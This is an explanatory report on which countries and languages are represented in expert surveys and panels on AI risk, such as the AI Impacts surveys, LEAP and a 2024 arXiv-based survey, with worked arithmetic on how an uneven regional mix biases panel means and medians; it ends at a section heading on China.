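# Geographic and linguistic representation on AI risk expert panels

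## What does it mean for an AI risk panel to be representative, and when does a gap bias its numbers?

An expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgments, often probabilities, from selected people. Researchers have run elicitations on artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2009, and many of the figures in debates about advanced AI come from them, such as estimates of when machines will outperform human workers and of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Geographic and linguistic representation concerns which countries the respondents come from and which languages they speak. A panel can be representative only of a particular target population, meaning the group whose views the organisers want to learn, and people who call a panel too American or too English-speaking often have different target populations in mind.

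### Mass surveys and invited panels

Most of the figures come from one of two designs. In a mass survey, the organisers write to everyone on a long list of published researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) believe that theirs, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is the largest. In October 2023 they contacted people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues, five conferences and a journal, and offered $50 for completing a questionnaire of about 16 minutes. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. Mass surveys suit questions about what a field thinks and how that changes. For example, the 2022 survey's aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060, and the 2023 survey's gave the same chance by 2047. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.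 A mass survey also has enough respondents to compare subgroups. In 2023 the HLMI comparison covered 624 people with first degrees from Asia and 414 with first degrees from North America.

An invited panel is smaller, and each member does more work. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying monthly in June 2025. Members include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. In the first three rounds, they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons. The organisers reward accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough to score.

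That effort makes it possible to ask harder questions, such as how likely an outcome is under a stated scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the May and June 2026 round, reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Some invited panels are much smaller still. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospect of conscious AI, the organisers recruited 67 people, mostly through research groups, academic networks and professional contacts.

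### Four ways to place one researcher

Suppose a researcher holds a Vietnamese passport, took her first degree in Beijing, works in Zurich and answers surveys in English. By nationality she belongs to the Global South, a loose term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. By undergraduate region she counts under Asia, or under China if the tally is by country. By country of work she is European, and by language of response she is grouped with Americans and Britons. A panel of fifty people like her would be entirely European if organisers reported country of work, but would have no Europeans if they reported nationality or undergraduate region.

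Each label is a proxy for something different. The country of a first degree may reflect the outlook a person formed early, and the country of a workplace her current colleagues and laws. The language of the questionnaire can affect how she understood the questions. Organisers also mix the labels. Grace and colleagues compare forecasts by undergraduate region, but they checked who had answered their email using a region guessed from public data, and reported on "people in Asia". Someone with a degree from Shanghai and a job in Toronto can therefore be counted as Asian in the forecast comparison and North American in the response check. A response rate for one grouping needs correcting before it is applied to the other.

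### Whose views should the panel convey?

An AI risk panel has at least three plausible target populations, which live in different places: the people who build AI, the people who know most about the question, and the people who will bear the consequences.

The people who build the most capable AI systems work mostly in the United States and China, with smaller groups in a few other rich countries. A global catastrophe would affect everyone, so a panel that represents the people affected should match the world's population. India and China would each supply a little over a sixth of its members, Africa close to a fifth, and the United States about one in 25. A panel that is half American might represent the builders about right, but its share of Americans is roughly twelve times their share of the world's population.

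If a panel is meant to represent people with relevant knowledge, the right share of panelists from each region depends on the question. Machine learning researchers are an obvious choice for forecasts of technical progress, wherever they are concentrated. A forecast about race dynamics (competition that pushes states or companies to develop AI faster or with less caution) calls for people who understand decision-making in Beijing as well as in Washington. A forecast about call centre automation requires people who know the labour markets of India and the Philippines.

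Existing panels have chosen which population to represent, sometimes without much discussion of geography. Grace and colleagues target a group close to the people who build AI, though it includes many academics who have never worked on a frontier system. Murphy and colleagues target the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult, which is a version of "people who know", and the mix of countries depends on which policymakers one has in mind. One of their sources for economists is a standing panel of US economists. Their comparison sample of the general public is weighted to match the US population, so the non-experts in LEAP represent a single country.

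An early poll by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom shows how much the choice of population can matter, even apart from geography. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the poll's 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose specialists might be expected to predict early success, while only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. Whether 72 is too many depends on whether the poll was meant to represent that specialism or AI research as a whole.

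### The bias of a mean

Once the target is fixed, the effect of a wrong mix of countries on an average is simple arithmetic. Let pᵣ be region r's share of the panel, tᵣ its share of the target population, and mᵣ the mean answer of people from that region. The panel mean is the sum of pᵣ × mᵣ over all regions, and the target mean is the sum of tᵣ × mᵣ. Subtract the second sum from the first:

bias = Σᵣ (pᵣ − tᵣ) × mᵣ

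Suppose region A supplies 80% of a panel but only 40% of the target population. People in region A put the chance of catastrophe at 4% on average, and everyone else puts it at 10%.

| | Panel share | Target share | Mean answer | (Panel − target) × answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 80% | 40% | 4% | +1.6 points |
| Everyone else | 20% | 60% | 10% | −4.0 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | −2.4 points |

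The panel mean is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2%. The target population's mean is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6%. The panel understates the target population's mean by 2.4 percentage points, or almost a third.

With only two groups, the formula simplifies to the excess share of region A times the difference between the two groups' answers, which here is 0.4 × (4 − 10) = −2.4. The bias is therefore zero if the panel has the right regional shares, however much the regions disagree, or if the regions answer alike, even if every panelist is from California. Either condition is still enough with three or more regions, where errors can also cancel by chance.

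A lopsided list of countries means that a panel's number could be wrong, but finding out whether it is requires checking how far the answers differ. The US Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* applies the same logic to household surveys, where missing people distort the results if their characteristics differ from those of the people counted.

It also follows that a panel's bias depends on the question. Suppose the same lopsided panel also forecasts when HLMI will arrive, and region A and everyone else give the same average date. The bias on that question is zero, even though the shares are as wrong as before. A panel with little bias on dates may still be biased on whether governments will cooperate.

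### Medians follow different rules

The formula does not apply to medians, which most panels publish. Suppose that, in the same example, everyone in region A answers exactly 4% and everyone else exactly 10%. The panel's median is then 4%, because four-fifths of its members are from region A, while the target population's median is 10%, because three-fifths of its members are from elsewhere. The medians differ by 6 points and the means by 2.4. If region A's share of the panel falls to 45%, the panel's median rises to 10% and matches the target population's, even though region A is still overrepresented and the means still differ by 0.3 points.

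Real answers are more spread out than this, so real medians usually jump less. But the median of a mixed group is still not the weighted average of the regional medians, so calculating how a different mix would move it requires the individual answers. There is still no gap if the shares match or the regional medians are identical. Otherwise, the shares and regional medians aren't enough to calculate its size.

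The mean and median of the same answers can also differ widely. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9% for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes of HLMI, such as human extinction. To estimate when HLMI will arrive, Grace and colleagues fit a probability curve to each respondent's answers and average the curves. The aggregate probability for any given year is therefore a mean, and the formula applies to it. The HLMI date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. Because this is not a mean of the respondents' individual years, the formula does not give its bias.

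### People never invited and people who did not answer

A region can fall short of its share of a panel through coverage gaps or nonresponse. A coverage gap arises when members of the target population are missing from the sampling frame, the list from which organisers draw their invitees. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Coverage error* uses the term undercoverage for this. Nonresponse occurs when invited people do not reply. It produces nonresponse bias only if their answers would have differed from those of the people who replied.

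Grace and colleagues' survey has both coverage gaps and nonresponse. If the target population is all AI researchers, someone who publishes only in Chinese-language journals falls into a coverage gap. So do about 1,700 of the roughly 21,800 people whose names the team collected, because it found no email address for them. The 85% of people with working addresses who did not take part are nonrespondents.

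Organisers can investigate nonresponse because they know whom they invited. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents, and found that people in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond. If people in Asia had made up 40% of invitees (an invented figure), this modest shortfall would have reduced their share of respondents to about 34%. With regional answers as far apart as in the worked example, the mean would move by about 0.4 points. No comparable check exists for coverage, because nobody has a record of everyone the invitation list left out.

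LEAP has the same limit. Murphy and colleagues adjust their results by raking, which reweights respondents until the sample matches set totals on several characteristics at once. Continent is one of these characteristics, and the totals come from the team's initial list of invitees. The team reports that the adjustment makes no substantial difference to any result. This is decent evidence that uneven response across continents did little to bias the results, but it isn't evidence about the effect of leaving experts off the list.

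A low response rate is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias. In one comparison, a survey with a 25% response rate and a more rigorous one with a 50% rate gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 items.

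Another of the Council's cases is less comforting. People who do volunteer work answer surveys more readily than people who don't, and this holds inside demographic groups as well as between them, so the usual weighting cannot repair the estimate. The analogue for AI panels would be a region whose few respondents are unusual for that region, perhaps because they trained abroad or follow English-language debates about AI risk. The simple formula ignores this possibility, because it assumes that panelists from a region answer like the rest of the region. If qᵣ is the mean answer of the panelists from region r, the full expression is:

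bias = Σᵣ (pᵣ − tᵣ) × mᵣ + Σᵣ pᵣ × (qᵣ − mᵣ)

Suppose the panelists from outside region A answer 7%, while the people they represent would answer 10%. The panel mean drops to 4.6% and the bias grows to −3 points. Correcting the regional shares raises the mean to 5.8%, still 1.8 points below the true 7.6%.

### Missing knowledge and legitimacy

Bias here means a gap between a panel's number and the number its target population would have given, not a gap between the panel's number and the truth. In the worked example, 7.6% is what the population believes, and the population may be wrong. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

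Two other complaints about narrow panels are often called bias. One is that the panel lacks knowledge. The LEAP round of mid-2026 asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and panelists based their arguments on the EU's AI Act and an American company's voluntary restraint. Had the question been about China, a panel without anyone who follows Chinese regulators could have missed the decisive fact, even if Chinese experts on average would have given the same probability. Proportional shares are a poor remedy for this. One well-informed member may be enough if the others read her reasons before settling on an answer, as they can in a Delphi exercise, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as expert consensus through repeated rounds of anonymous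 feedback. If the organisers simply take a median of separate answers, her knowledge will barely affect the result, and adding thirty people of the same nationality with no special knowledge would not help either. The test for missing knowledge is the panel's accuracy on questions that have since resolved.

The other complaint is about legitimacy. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would kill people in countries with no one on the panel, and people in those countries may fairly object to others deciding how much of that risk is acceptable. The objection holds even if including them would leave every number unchanged, so evidence that regions agree does not answer it. It is stronger when a government treats the panel's estimate as permission to proceed than when the panel only estimates a probability. Weighting does not answer it either, because tripling the weight on three Kenyan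 respondents changes the average but not the number of Kenyans consulted.

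## Which countries do the experts in the main AI risk elicitations come from?

Americans and Britons dominate mass surveys of AI researchers less than critics of AI risk panels often claim. In surveys from 2016, 2019 and 2023, more respondents had first degrees from Asia than from North America. In a 2024 survey that asked where people work, more respondents worked in the European Union than in the United States. The criticism may be more accurate for small invited panels, but it is harder to test there.

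### The invitation lists

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known series of surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the first. In 2016 the team contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same conferences and received 524 responses between September 2019 and March 2020. The forecasts use only 296 of these responses, because 214 respondents skipped the forecasting questions and another 14 gave unusable answers.

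The next survey in the series, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), also drew on NeurIPS and ICML. The organisers randomly split the two conferences' 2021 authors between their own survey and another team's, contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 responses. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, but 58% of participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML. AI Impacts ran a newer survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

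For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London built a much wider list. They collected 43,325 papers from four AI-related categories of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, and invited a random 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors in June and July 2024. They offered no payment and received 4,260 usable responses, about 1,500 more than the 2023 survey. The list includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worries them, and they criticise AI Impacts for asking for probabilities of human extinction.

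| Survey | Fielded | Respondents | Invitation list | Language | Geographic breakdown | Missing from the breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 | Authors at NIPS and ICML, 2015 | Questions published in English | First degree (211 people): Asia 68, North America 64, Europe 58, other 21 | Country of work |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019–20 | 524, with 296 in the forecasts | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, 2018 | Questions published in English | First degree (245 people): Asia 94, Europe 73, North America 67, other 11 | Region of 44 people who forecast HLMI |
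| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | Random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | Questions published in English | None | Counts for every region and country |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 | Authors at six venues, 2022 | Questions published in English | First degree (1,609 people): Asia 624, Europe 499, North America 414, other 72 | Country of work; individual countries |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 4,260 | Random authors of AI papers on arXiv, 2020–24 | English only | Country of work (3,765 people): EU 29%, US 25%, UK 11%, China 8% | Country of first degree |

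O'Donovan and colleagues state that their questionnaire was available only in English and that the people on their list had published in English. The organisers of the other four surveys published their questions in English, which suggests that everyone answered in English. None of the geographic counts shows respondents' first languages, so the "Asia" row may include people who grew up speaking English in Singapore, and the "North America" row people who grew up speaking French in Quebec.

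The regional mix in 2022 was probably close to what the 2016 and 2019 surveys found, because the invitees came from the same two conferences. The empty cell for 2022 is therefore not evidence that the survey was unusually American. The organisers must have recorded where people studied, because Grace and colleagues report that respondents educated in Asia and North America gave different HLMI dates in 2022 as well. But without each region's share, nobody can work out how far the 2022 averages would move under a different mix. AI Impacts has released an anonymised dataset, which could fill the gap if it includes region.

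AI Impacts also thanks a few hundred of the 2022 participants by name. Guessing the missing country breakdown from those names would be a mistake, since someone with a Chinese surname may have been born in California and always worked there.

### First degrees in the AI Impacts surveys

Of the 1,609 people in the 2023 regional comparison, 39% took their first degree in Asia, 31% in Europe, 26% in North America and 4% elsewhere. The comparison uses answers to the HLMI question, which the organisers put to a random subset of the 2,778 respondents, so these shares should be close to those of the full sample. Region is missing for about 105 (6%) of the 1,714 people who gave usable answers.

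The mix has apparently shifted towards Asia since 2016, when the corresponding shares were 32% for Asia, 27% for Europe, 30% for North America and 10% for the rest of the world. Most of the change had happened by 2019, when Asia's share was 38% and the rest of the world's was 4%.

Some or all of this shift may reflect a change in how the surveys grouped countries. In 2016 Grace and colleagues put the Middle East under "other regions", together with South America, Africa and Oceania. A separate table in the same paper shows that about 7% of respondents had first degrees from the Middle East and only 1.5% from all the remaining regions combined. If the later surveys counted countries such as Israel and Iran as Asian, that alone could raise Asia's share from 32% to nearly 40%, and it would also explain why "other" shrank by more than half. The fall in North America's share, from 30% to 26%,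 does not depend on how the Middle East is classified.

A survey can cover many countries and still include very few people from some regions. The 2016 respondents came from 43 countries, but only 1.5% were from South America, Africa and Oceania combined. That is about six people, based on the 406 respondents in the table (the paper gives 352 elsewhere).

### Why a first degree does not show where someone works

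The 2016 team used undergraduate institution as a proxy for country of origin, and warned that many of its Asian respondents were now studying or working outside Asia. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this proxy misclassifies up to 20% of people, since some students leave their home country before university.

As a guide to workplace it could be much worse. Suppose that 40% of the 624 people with Asian first degrees in the 2023 comparison now work in North America, and that nobody else has moved (both assumptions are invented). About 250 people then change columns:

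| | By first degree | By country of work, if 40% moved |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 624 (39%) | 374 (23%) |
| Europe | 499 (31%) | 499 (31%) |
| North America | 414 (26%) | 664 (41%) |
| Other regions | 72 (4%) | 72 (4%) |

With the same respondents, North America could move from third place to first and Asia from first to third. The published counts are compatible with either ranking. They show that the 2023 survey reached many people who were educated in Asia, but not that it reached many who work in Asian laboratories, live under Asian governments or hear the debates about AI there.

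In these surveys, figures for "Asia" mostly reflect China and India. In 2016, 56 of the 68 respondents with Asian first degrees had studied in one of those two countries, and in 2019 it was 66 of 94. China supplied more respondents than India in both years. The rest of the continent, including Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam, accounted for 12 respondents in 2016 and 28 in 2019.

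### Where people worked in the 2024 survey

O’Donovan and colleagues asked respondents which country they worked in. The 3,765 who named one worked in 92 countries. The paper reports that 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom, 8% in China and 29% in the European Union.

It is unclear whether those percentages are shares of all 4,260 respondents or only of the 3,765 who gave a country. The paper also says that 714 respondents, or 17%, work in low- and middle-income countries, and 714 is 17% of the larger total but 19% of the smaller one. If the other percentages also use the larger total, the shares among respondents who gave a country are about 28% for the United States, 12% for the United Kingdom, 9% for China and 33% for the European Union. The rankings are the same either way, but an analyst who wanted to reweight the answers would need to know which total was used.

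The 714 respondents in low- and middle-income countries are also concentrated, with 60% of them, or roughly 430, in China and India. China accounts for 8% of all respondents who named a country, which leaves India with around 100, or about 3%. The other 290 or so are spread over 45 countries, an average of six each. Even a survey with thousands of respondents can therefore have too few from Nigeria or Bangladesh to support conclusions about researchers there as a group.

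### Do the United States and the United Kingdom dominate the mass surveys?

None of the regional counts separates Britain from the rest of Europe, but two of the papers list the four countries where the most respondents took their first degrees. In 2016 these were the United States (53), China (36), India (20) and France (16). Britain is not on the list, so at most 16 respondents took their first degrees there. In 2019 the four were the United States (59), China (41), India (25) and Germany (17), so the maximum for Britain is 17. If "Europe" in these papers includes Britain, subtracting Britain's maximum from the European total gives a minimum for the rest of Europe.

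| | First degree, 2016 | First degree, 2019 | Country of work, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 24% | 25–28% |
| United Kingdom | at most 8% | at most 7% | 11–12% |
| US and UK together | at most 33% | at most 31% | 36–41% |
| Europe without the UK | at least 20% | at least 23% | 29–33% (EU only) |
| China | 17% | 17% | 8–9% |
| India | 9% | 10% | about 3% |

On these figures, the United States has the most respondents of any country by either measure, but never more than about 28%. Adding Britain brings the total to no more than a third by first degree and about two-fifths by country of work. The limit is looser for 2023. North America as a whole accounted for 26% of first degrees, so the United States had at most that share, and Britain's share is somewhere within Europe's 31%.

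The two measures come from different surveys, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between them is due to migration. China and India together supplied about 27% of respondents by first degree in 2019, but only 11% or 12% by country of work in 2024. Chinese and Indian graduates moving abroad could explain part of that difference, but if it explained all of it, the share of the United States, a favourite destination, should have risen a good deal, and it hardly rises. The lists of people surveyed must therefore differ as well. The 2024 survey included many applied researchers who never publish at NeurIPS or ICML, and perhaps Europe has a larger proportion of such researchers. A British university's name on the invitation may also have encouraged replies from Britain.

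The 2024 survey therefore cannot fill in the missing workplace data for the AI Impacts surveys. NeurIPS and ICML authors could be far more concentrated in the United States than the authors on the London team's list, and the first-degree counts would not show it. The claim that Americans and Britons dominate is wrong for the 2024 survey by country of work and for the 2016 and 2019 conference surveys by country of first degree. Whether it is true of the conference surveys by country of work is unknown.

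Complaints about geographic representation most often overlook continental Europe. In the mass surveys, it supplied at least a fifth of respondents in 2016 and 2019, counted by where they took their first degree, and the EU alone supplied more people than the United States in 2024. The EU figure leaves out Switzerland and Norway, so the total for the continent is higher. Tables that report only "Europe" or "the West" don't distinguish these respondents from Britons or Americans. France made the top four countries in 2016 with 16 people, and Germany did in 2019 with 17, so a few more replies from other countries could have changed the list.

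### Invited panels

Invited panels have no ready-made list to recruit from, such as a conference's author list. The organisers choose whom to approach, and they tend to choose people they know or know of. The 67-person survey on digital minds recruited mostly through networks and contacts, and LEAP drew some of its economists from a US panel. This is a good reason to expect these panels to resemble their organisers' surroundings, which are largely American and British. But the recruitment method doesn't establish which countries the panellists come from, and a well-connected organiser could also use those contacts to reach people in Beijing or Nairobi.

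The LEAP team knows which continent its members are on, but continent is too coarse to show what share of them are American or British. It groups Americans with Canadians and Mexicans, and Britons with Germans and Poles. A panel that was 55% North American and 30% European, for example, might be 80% American and British, or only 45%.

Some expert groups are also so small that one or two people can noticeably change the national shares. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters to estimate threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. According to Grace and colleagues' summary, the results cover 88 superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions), 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. The last group gave the highest median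 probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, at 4.75%. Replacing two Americans with two Indians in that group would lower the American share by 13 percentage points and raise the Indian share by the same amount.

Small panels can also come out lopsided by luck. Imagine that 40% of all the suitable experts in the world work in the United States or the United Kingdom, which is near the upper estimate from the 2024 survey, and that organisers pick names from a hat:

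| Panel size | Usual range for the US and UK share |
|---|---|
| 15 | 20% to 60% |
| 67 | 28% to 52% |
| 2,778 | 38% to 42% |

If half the respondents were American or British, that would be strong evidence of biased recruitment in a mass survey but weak evidence in a panel of 67. This difference matters for judging the organisers, but an excess of Americans distorts the panel's average equally whether it arose because organisers recruited their friends or by chance.

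US and UK experts are therefore more likely to dominate invited panels than mass surveys, though the way panels recruit doesn't prove that they do. Panel organisers could easily check. Unlike a survey team that emails 20,000 people, they choose only a few dozen or a few hundred experts and can look up where each one works. They could then publish totals by country, merging countries with only one or two members so that nobody is identified.

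### How the shares compare with the field

For the 2016 survey it is possible to estimate the regional mix of everyone on the invitation list. Grace and colleagues looked up the first degrees of 399 authors who had not replied. Weighting respondents and nonrespondents by their shares of the invitation list gives an estimate for all the authors on it:

| First degree | Respondents, 2016 | All invited authors (estimate) |
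|---|---|---|
| Asia | 31% | 33% |
| Europe | 27% | 24% |
| North America | 25% | 23% |
| Middle East | 7% | 6% |
| Other regions | 1.5% | 1% |
| Unknown | 8% | 12% |

The two columns are close, and the gaps for the named regions are small enough to be due to chance. So in 2016 the respondents were a fair sample of NIPS and ICML authors, at least by region of first degree. If the survey had too many Americans, the cause was who publishes at those conferences rather than who responded. The table doesn't cover AI researchers who publish elsewhere, and it describes people who published in 2015, when the field was much smaller. A similar comparison for the 2023 survey would require counting the people who published at all six venues in 2022, ideally by country of work as well as first degree.

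Zhang and colleagues say that their survey had more global coverage than the other surveys of AI researchers they reviewed, though its regional mix was much like that of the 2023 survey. Because they compared their coverage only with other surveys, their sample could still fall well short of representing the field.

In the 2024 survey, China's share of respondents looks the least representative. The survey has about three respondents in the United States, and more than three in the European Union, for each one in China. The people who build frontier AI are concentrated in the United States and China, so as a sample of them, the survey has too few people in China and too many in Europe. It also has too many academics, since 77% of respondents work at universities or research organisations. O’Donovan and colleagues describe their approach as a convenience sample of people active in AI research,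 and did not set out to represent frontier developers. A ratio of three to one could be more accurate for that broader population, though it would still be surprising if China had so few of the world's AI researchers.

All of these surveys are far from representative of the world's population, and in similar ways. The United States and the United Kingdom have about 5% of the world's people but 36% to 41% of the 2024 respondents, seven or eight times their share. Asia has close to 60% of the world's people and 39% of the first degrees in the 2023 comparison, a much smaller gap than the complaint about American and British dominance would suggest. India's gap is larger. It has more than a sixth of the world's people, but a tenth of the first degrees in 2019 and about 3% of the workplaces in 2024. Africa's share is too small to be listed separately in any of the three surveys that give regional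 counts.

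## Why are experts from China, the Global South and non-English-speaking countries missing?

Most of these experts are probably missing because nobody invited them. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people in Asia answered less often than other invitees, but the difference is too small to explain a large shortfall. Grace and colleagues give no response rate for Africa or Latin America, so the case for those regions is based on how few of their experts are on invitation lists.

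### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

To count in the 2023 survey, a researcher had to publish at one of six venues, have an email address that the organisers could find, receive the message and decide to answer it. Grace and colleagues report how many people remained after each step:

| Step | People remaining | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Published at one of the six venues in 2022 | about 21,800 | Unknown |
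| Organisers found an email address | 20,066 (92%) | about 1,700 |
| Invitation did not bounce | 18,459 | 1,607 (8%) |
| Opened the questionnaire | 3,270 | 15,189 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 (15% of working addresses) | 492 |
| Finished | 2,650 (95% of respondents) | 128 |

Losing people at a step changes the geographic mix only if some regions lose proportionally more than others. There are no regional figures for missing and bounced addresses, but one reason to suspect a skew is that many Chinese researchers share the same romanised name, which makes it harder to find the right address. Some invitations to the following year's survey reached the wrong people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%. They then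 discarded 472 replies from people they had invited by mistake, which left the respondents in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. If those mistakes were mix-ups between people with the same name, Chinese authors were probably the most affected, but that is a guess.

The organisers measured willingness to answer by checking who had not responded. People in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, or about 126 replies per 1,000 invitees instead of 150. Other groups differed more. People with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a survey of AI researchers' immigration preferences, checked 446 nonrespondents and also found that those who answered were less cited and more often academics. An engineer at a Chinese AI company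 therefore belongs to two groups that respond less often, though part of the lower response rate in Asia may be explained by how many invitees there work in industry.

It isn't entirely clear whom the 84% describes. The published paper applies it to "people in Asia", but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead researcher, applies it to people who were undergraduates there. If the second description is right, the rate among people who still live in Asia could be lower. For example, if half the group had moved to North America or Europe and responded at the average rate, the half who stayed would have responded at 68% of that rate.

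### Can nonresponse explain a large gap?

The figures allow a rough test. Suppose again that 40% of the names on the list belonged to people in Asia. The organisers lost 15% of all names to missing or bounced addresses, and the unknown is how many of those names were Asian:

| Assumption about lost addresses | Asia's share of names | Share of working addresses | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
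| Same loss rate everywhere | 40% | 40% | 34% |
| Asian authors twice as likely to be lost | 40% | 37% | 31% |
| Every lost address was Asian | 40% | 29% | 24% |

Even in the last row, which is unrealistically pessimistic, Asia supplies almost a quarter of respondents. So if a survey of this kind drew 10% of its respondents from a region that should have supplied 40%, most of the shortfall would have to come from the list itself.

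Coverage gaps, where a country's experts are never invited, can exclude many more countries than nonresponse can. In 2016, Grace and colleagues checked the backgrounds of roughly 800 invited authors, who came from 52 countries. The respondents among them came from 43. The nine countries without respondents probably had only one or two invited authors each, so chance alone could explain their absence. But well over a hundred other countries had nobody among the 800, and most of them would still have been missing if the response rate had been higher.

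This argument by elimination covers Asia as a whole, and China could have a much lower response rate than the rest of the continent without changing the Asian average much. If China supplied half of the Asian invitees and responded at 60% of the overall average rate, the other Asian invitees would need to respond at 108% of that rate to produce the published figure, which is quite possible.

### Venues, fares and visas

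Publishing at a leading AI conference usually requires at least one author to pay a registration fee, and often someone to travel. Both cost more relative to local salaries in Lagos or Dhaka than in London, and researchers from Lagos or Dhaka are more likely to need a visa. These are plausible reasons why so few people from the Global South are on the survey organisers' lists, but the organisers have not measured how many people each one excludes.

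Visa problems should matter less when survey organisers invite authors than when they invite conference attendees. AI Impacts invites authors to its surveys, so someone whose visa application fails still gets an invitation if a co-author presents the paper. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that one group in the Müller and Bostrom poll consisted of participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki. Anyone who could not get to Greece could not be in that group. Organisers who need attendees could include people who joined online.

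The remedy for a narrow choice of venues is to add regional ones, such as Chinese-language journals or the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning gathering. Adding more international, English-language venues does little. When AI Impacts went from two such venues to six, the share of respondents with Asian first degrees was almost the same as in the 2019 survey of the original two. Authors from the four new venues and those from the original two also gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) only about three months apart.

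O'Donovan and colleagues' much wider list, drawn from arXiv, reached respondents in 92 countries, although some increase was to be expected because they had about twelve times as many respondents as the 2016 survey. The wider list may also have drawn a poorer response. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4% and notes that O'Donovan and colleagues don't appear to report any attempt to measure nonresponse bias. AI Impacts runs the competing survey, but its criticism matters because, without a comparison like the one from 2023, nobody can tell whether China's 8% in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey reflects who was on the list or who replied.

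Selecting experts by publication venue also selects them by subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who objected that the 2023 survey left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on AI and ethics. The survey's choice of venues would exclude nearly all AI experts from a country where most of them are lawyers and social scientists, however good its universities are.

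### Payment and the decision to answer

Before the main mailing in 2023, the organisers offered $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. This is the best evidence for any recruitment remedy in the AI surveys, because random assignment rules out most other explanations for the difference.

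The payment service refused to send the $50 reward to some participants, and the invitation warned that in some countries only a donation to charity would be available. Grace and colleagues don't name the countries, so we can't assume that China was among them. But if a donation persuades fewer people to respond than $50 does, the reward raises response rates less in the restricted countries than elsewhere, which widens the gap between them. Where participants can be paid, the reward could raise response rates more in poorer countries, since $50 buys more in Nairobi than in Zurich.

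Organisers can offer rewards that don't require a bank transfer, such as co-authorship. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a large 2025 study, lists many of the study's panelists as co-authors and thanks others by name. Academics everywhere value publications, but it is not known whether co-authorship brings in more people from restricted countries than a charity donation would. A pilot like the one in 2023 could test this cheaply.

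Individuals who refused have given reasons unrelated to geography. Mitchell told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI society, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction.

A local partner might help with the first problem, since researchers would recognize their own professional association as the sender. Müller and Bostrom tried something similar in 2013 with the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. They could not obtain members' individual addresses, so they sent the request and reminders to its mailing list. The list reached published researchers in a country that a conference list might barely cover. But using it meant giving up individual invitations, which let surveyors remind only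 the people who haven't answered and compare them with those who have. AI Impacts has found that different logos and affiliations in its invitations produce similar response rates. This is slight evidence against the idea that the sender matters, but the affiliations in its 2023 emails were Oxford, Bonn and AI Impacts itself, so it is weak evidence about how people would respond to an invitation from Tsinghua or the University of Nairobi.

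### Constraints that may be particular to China

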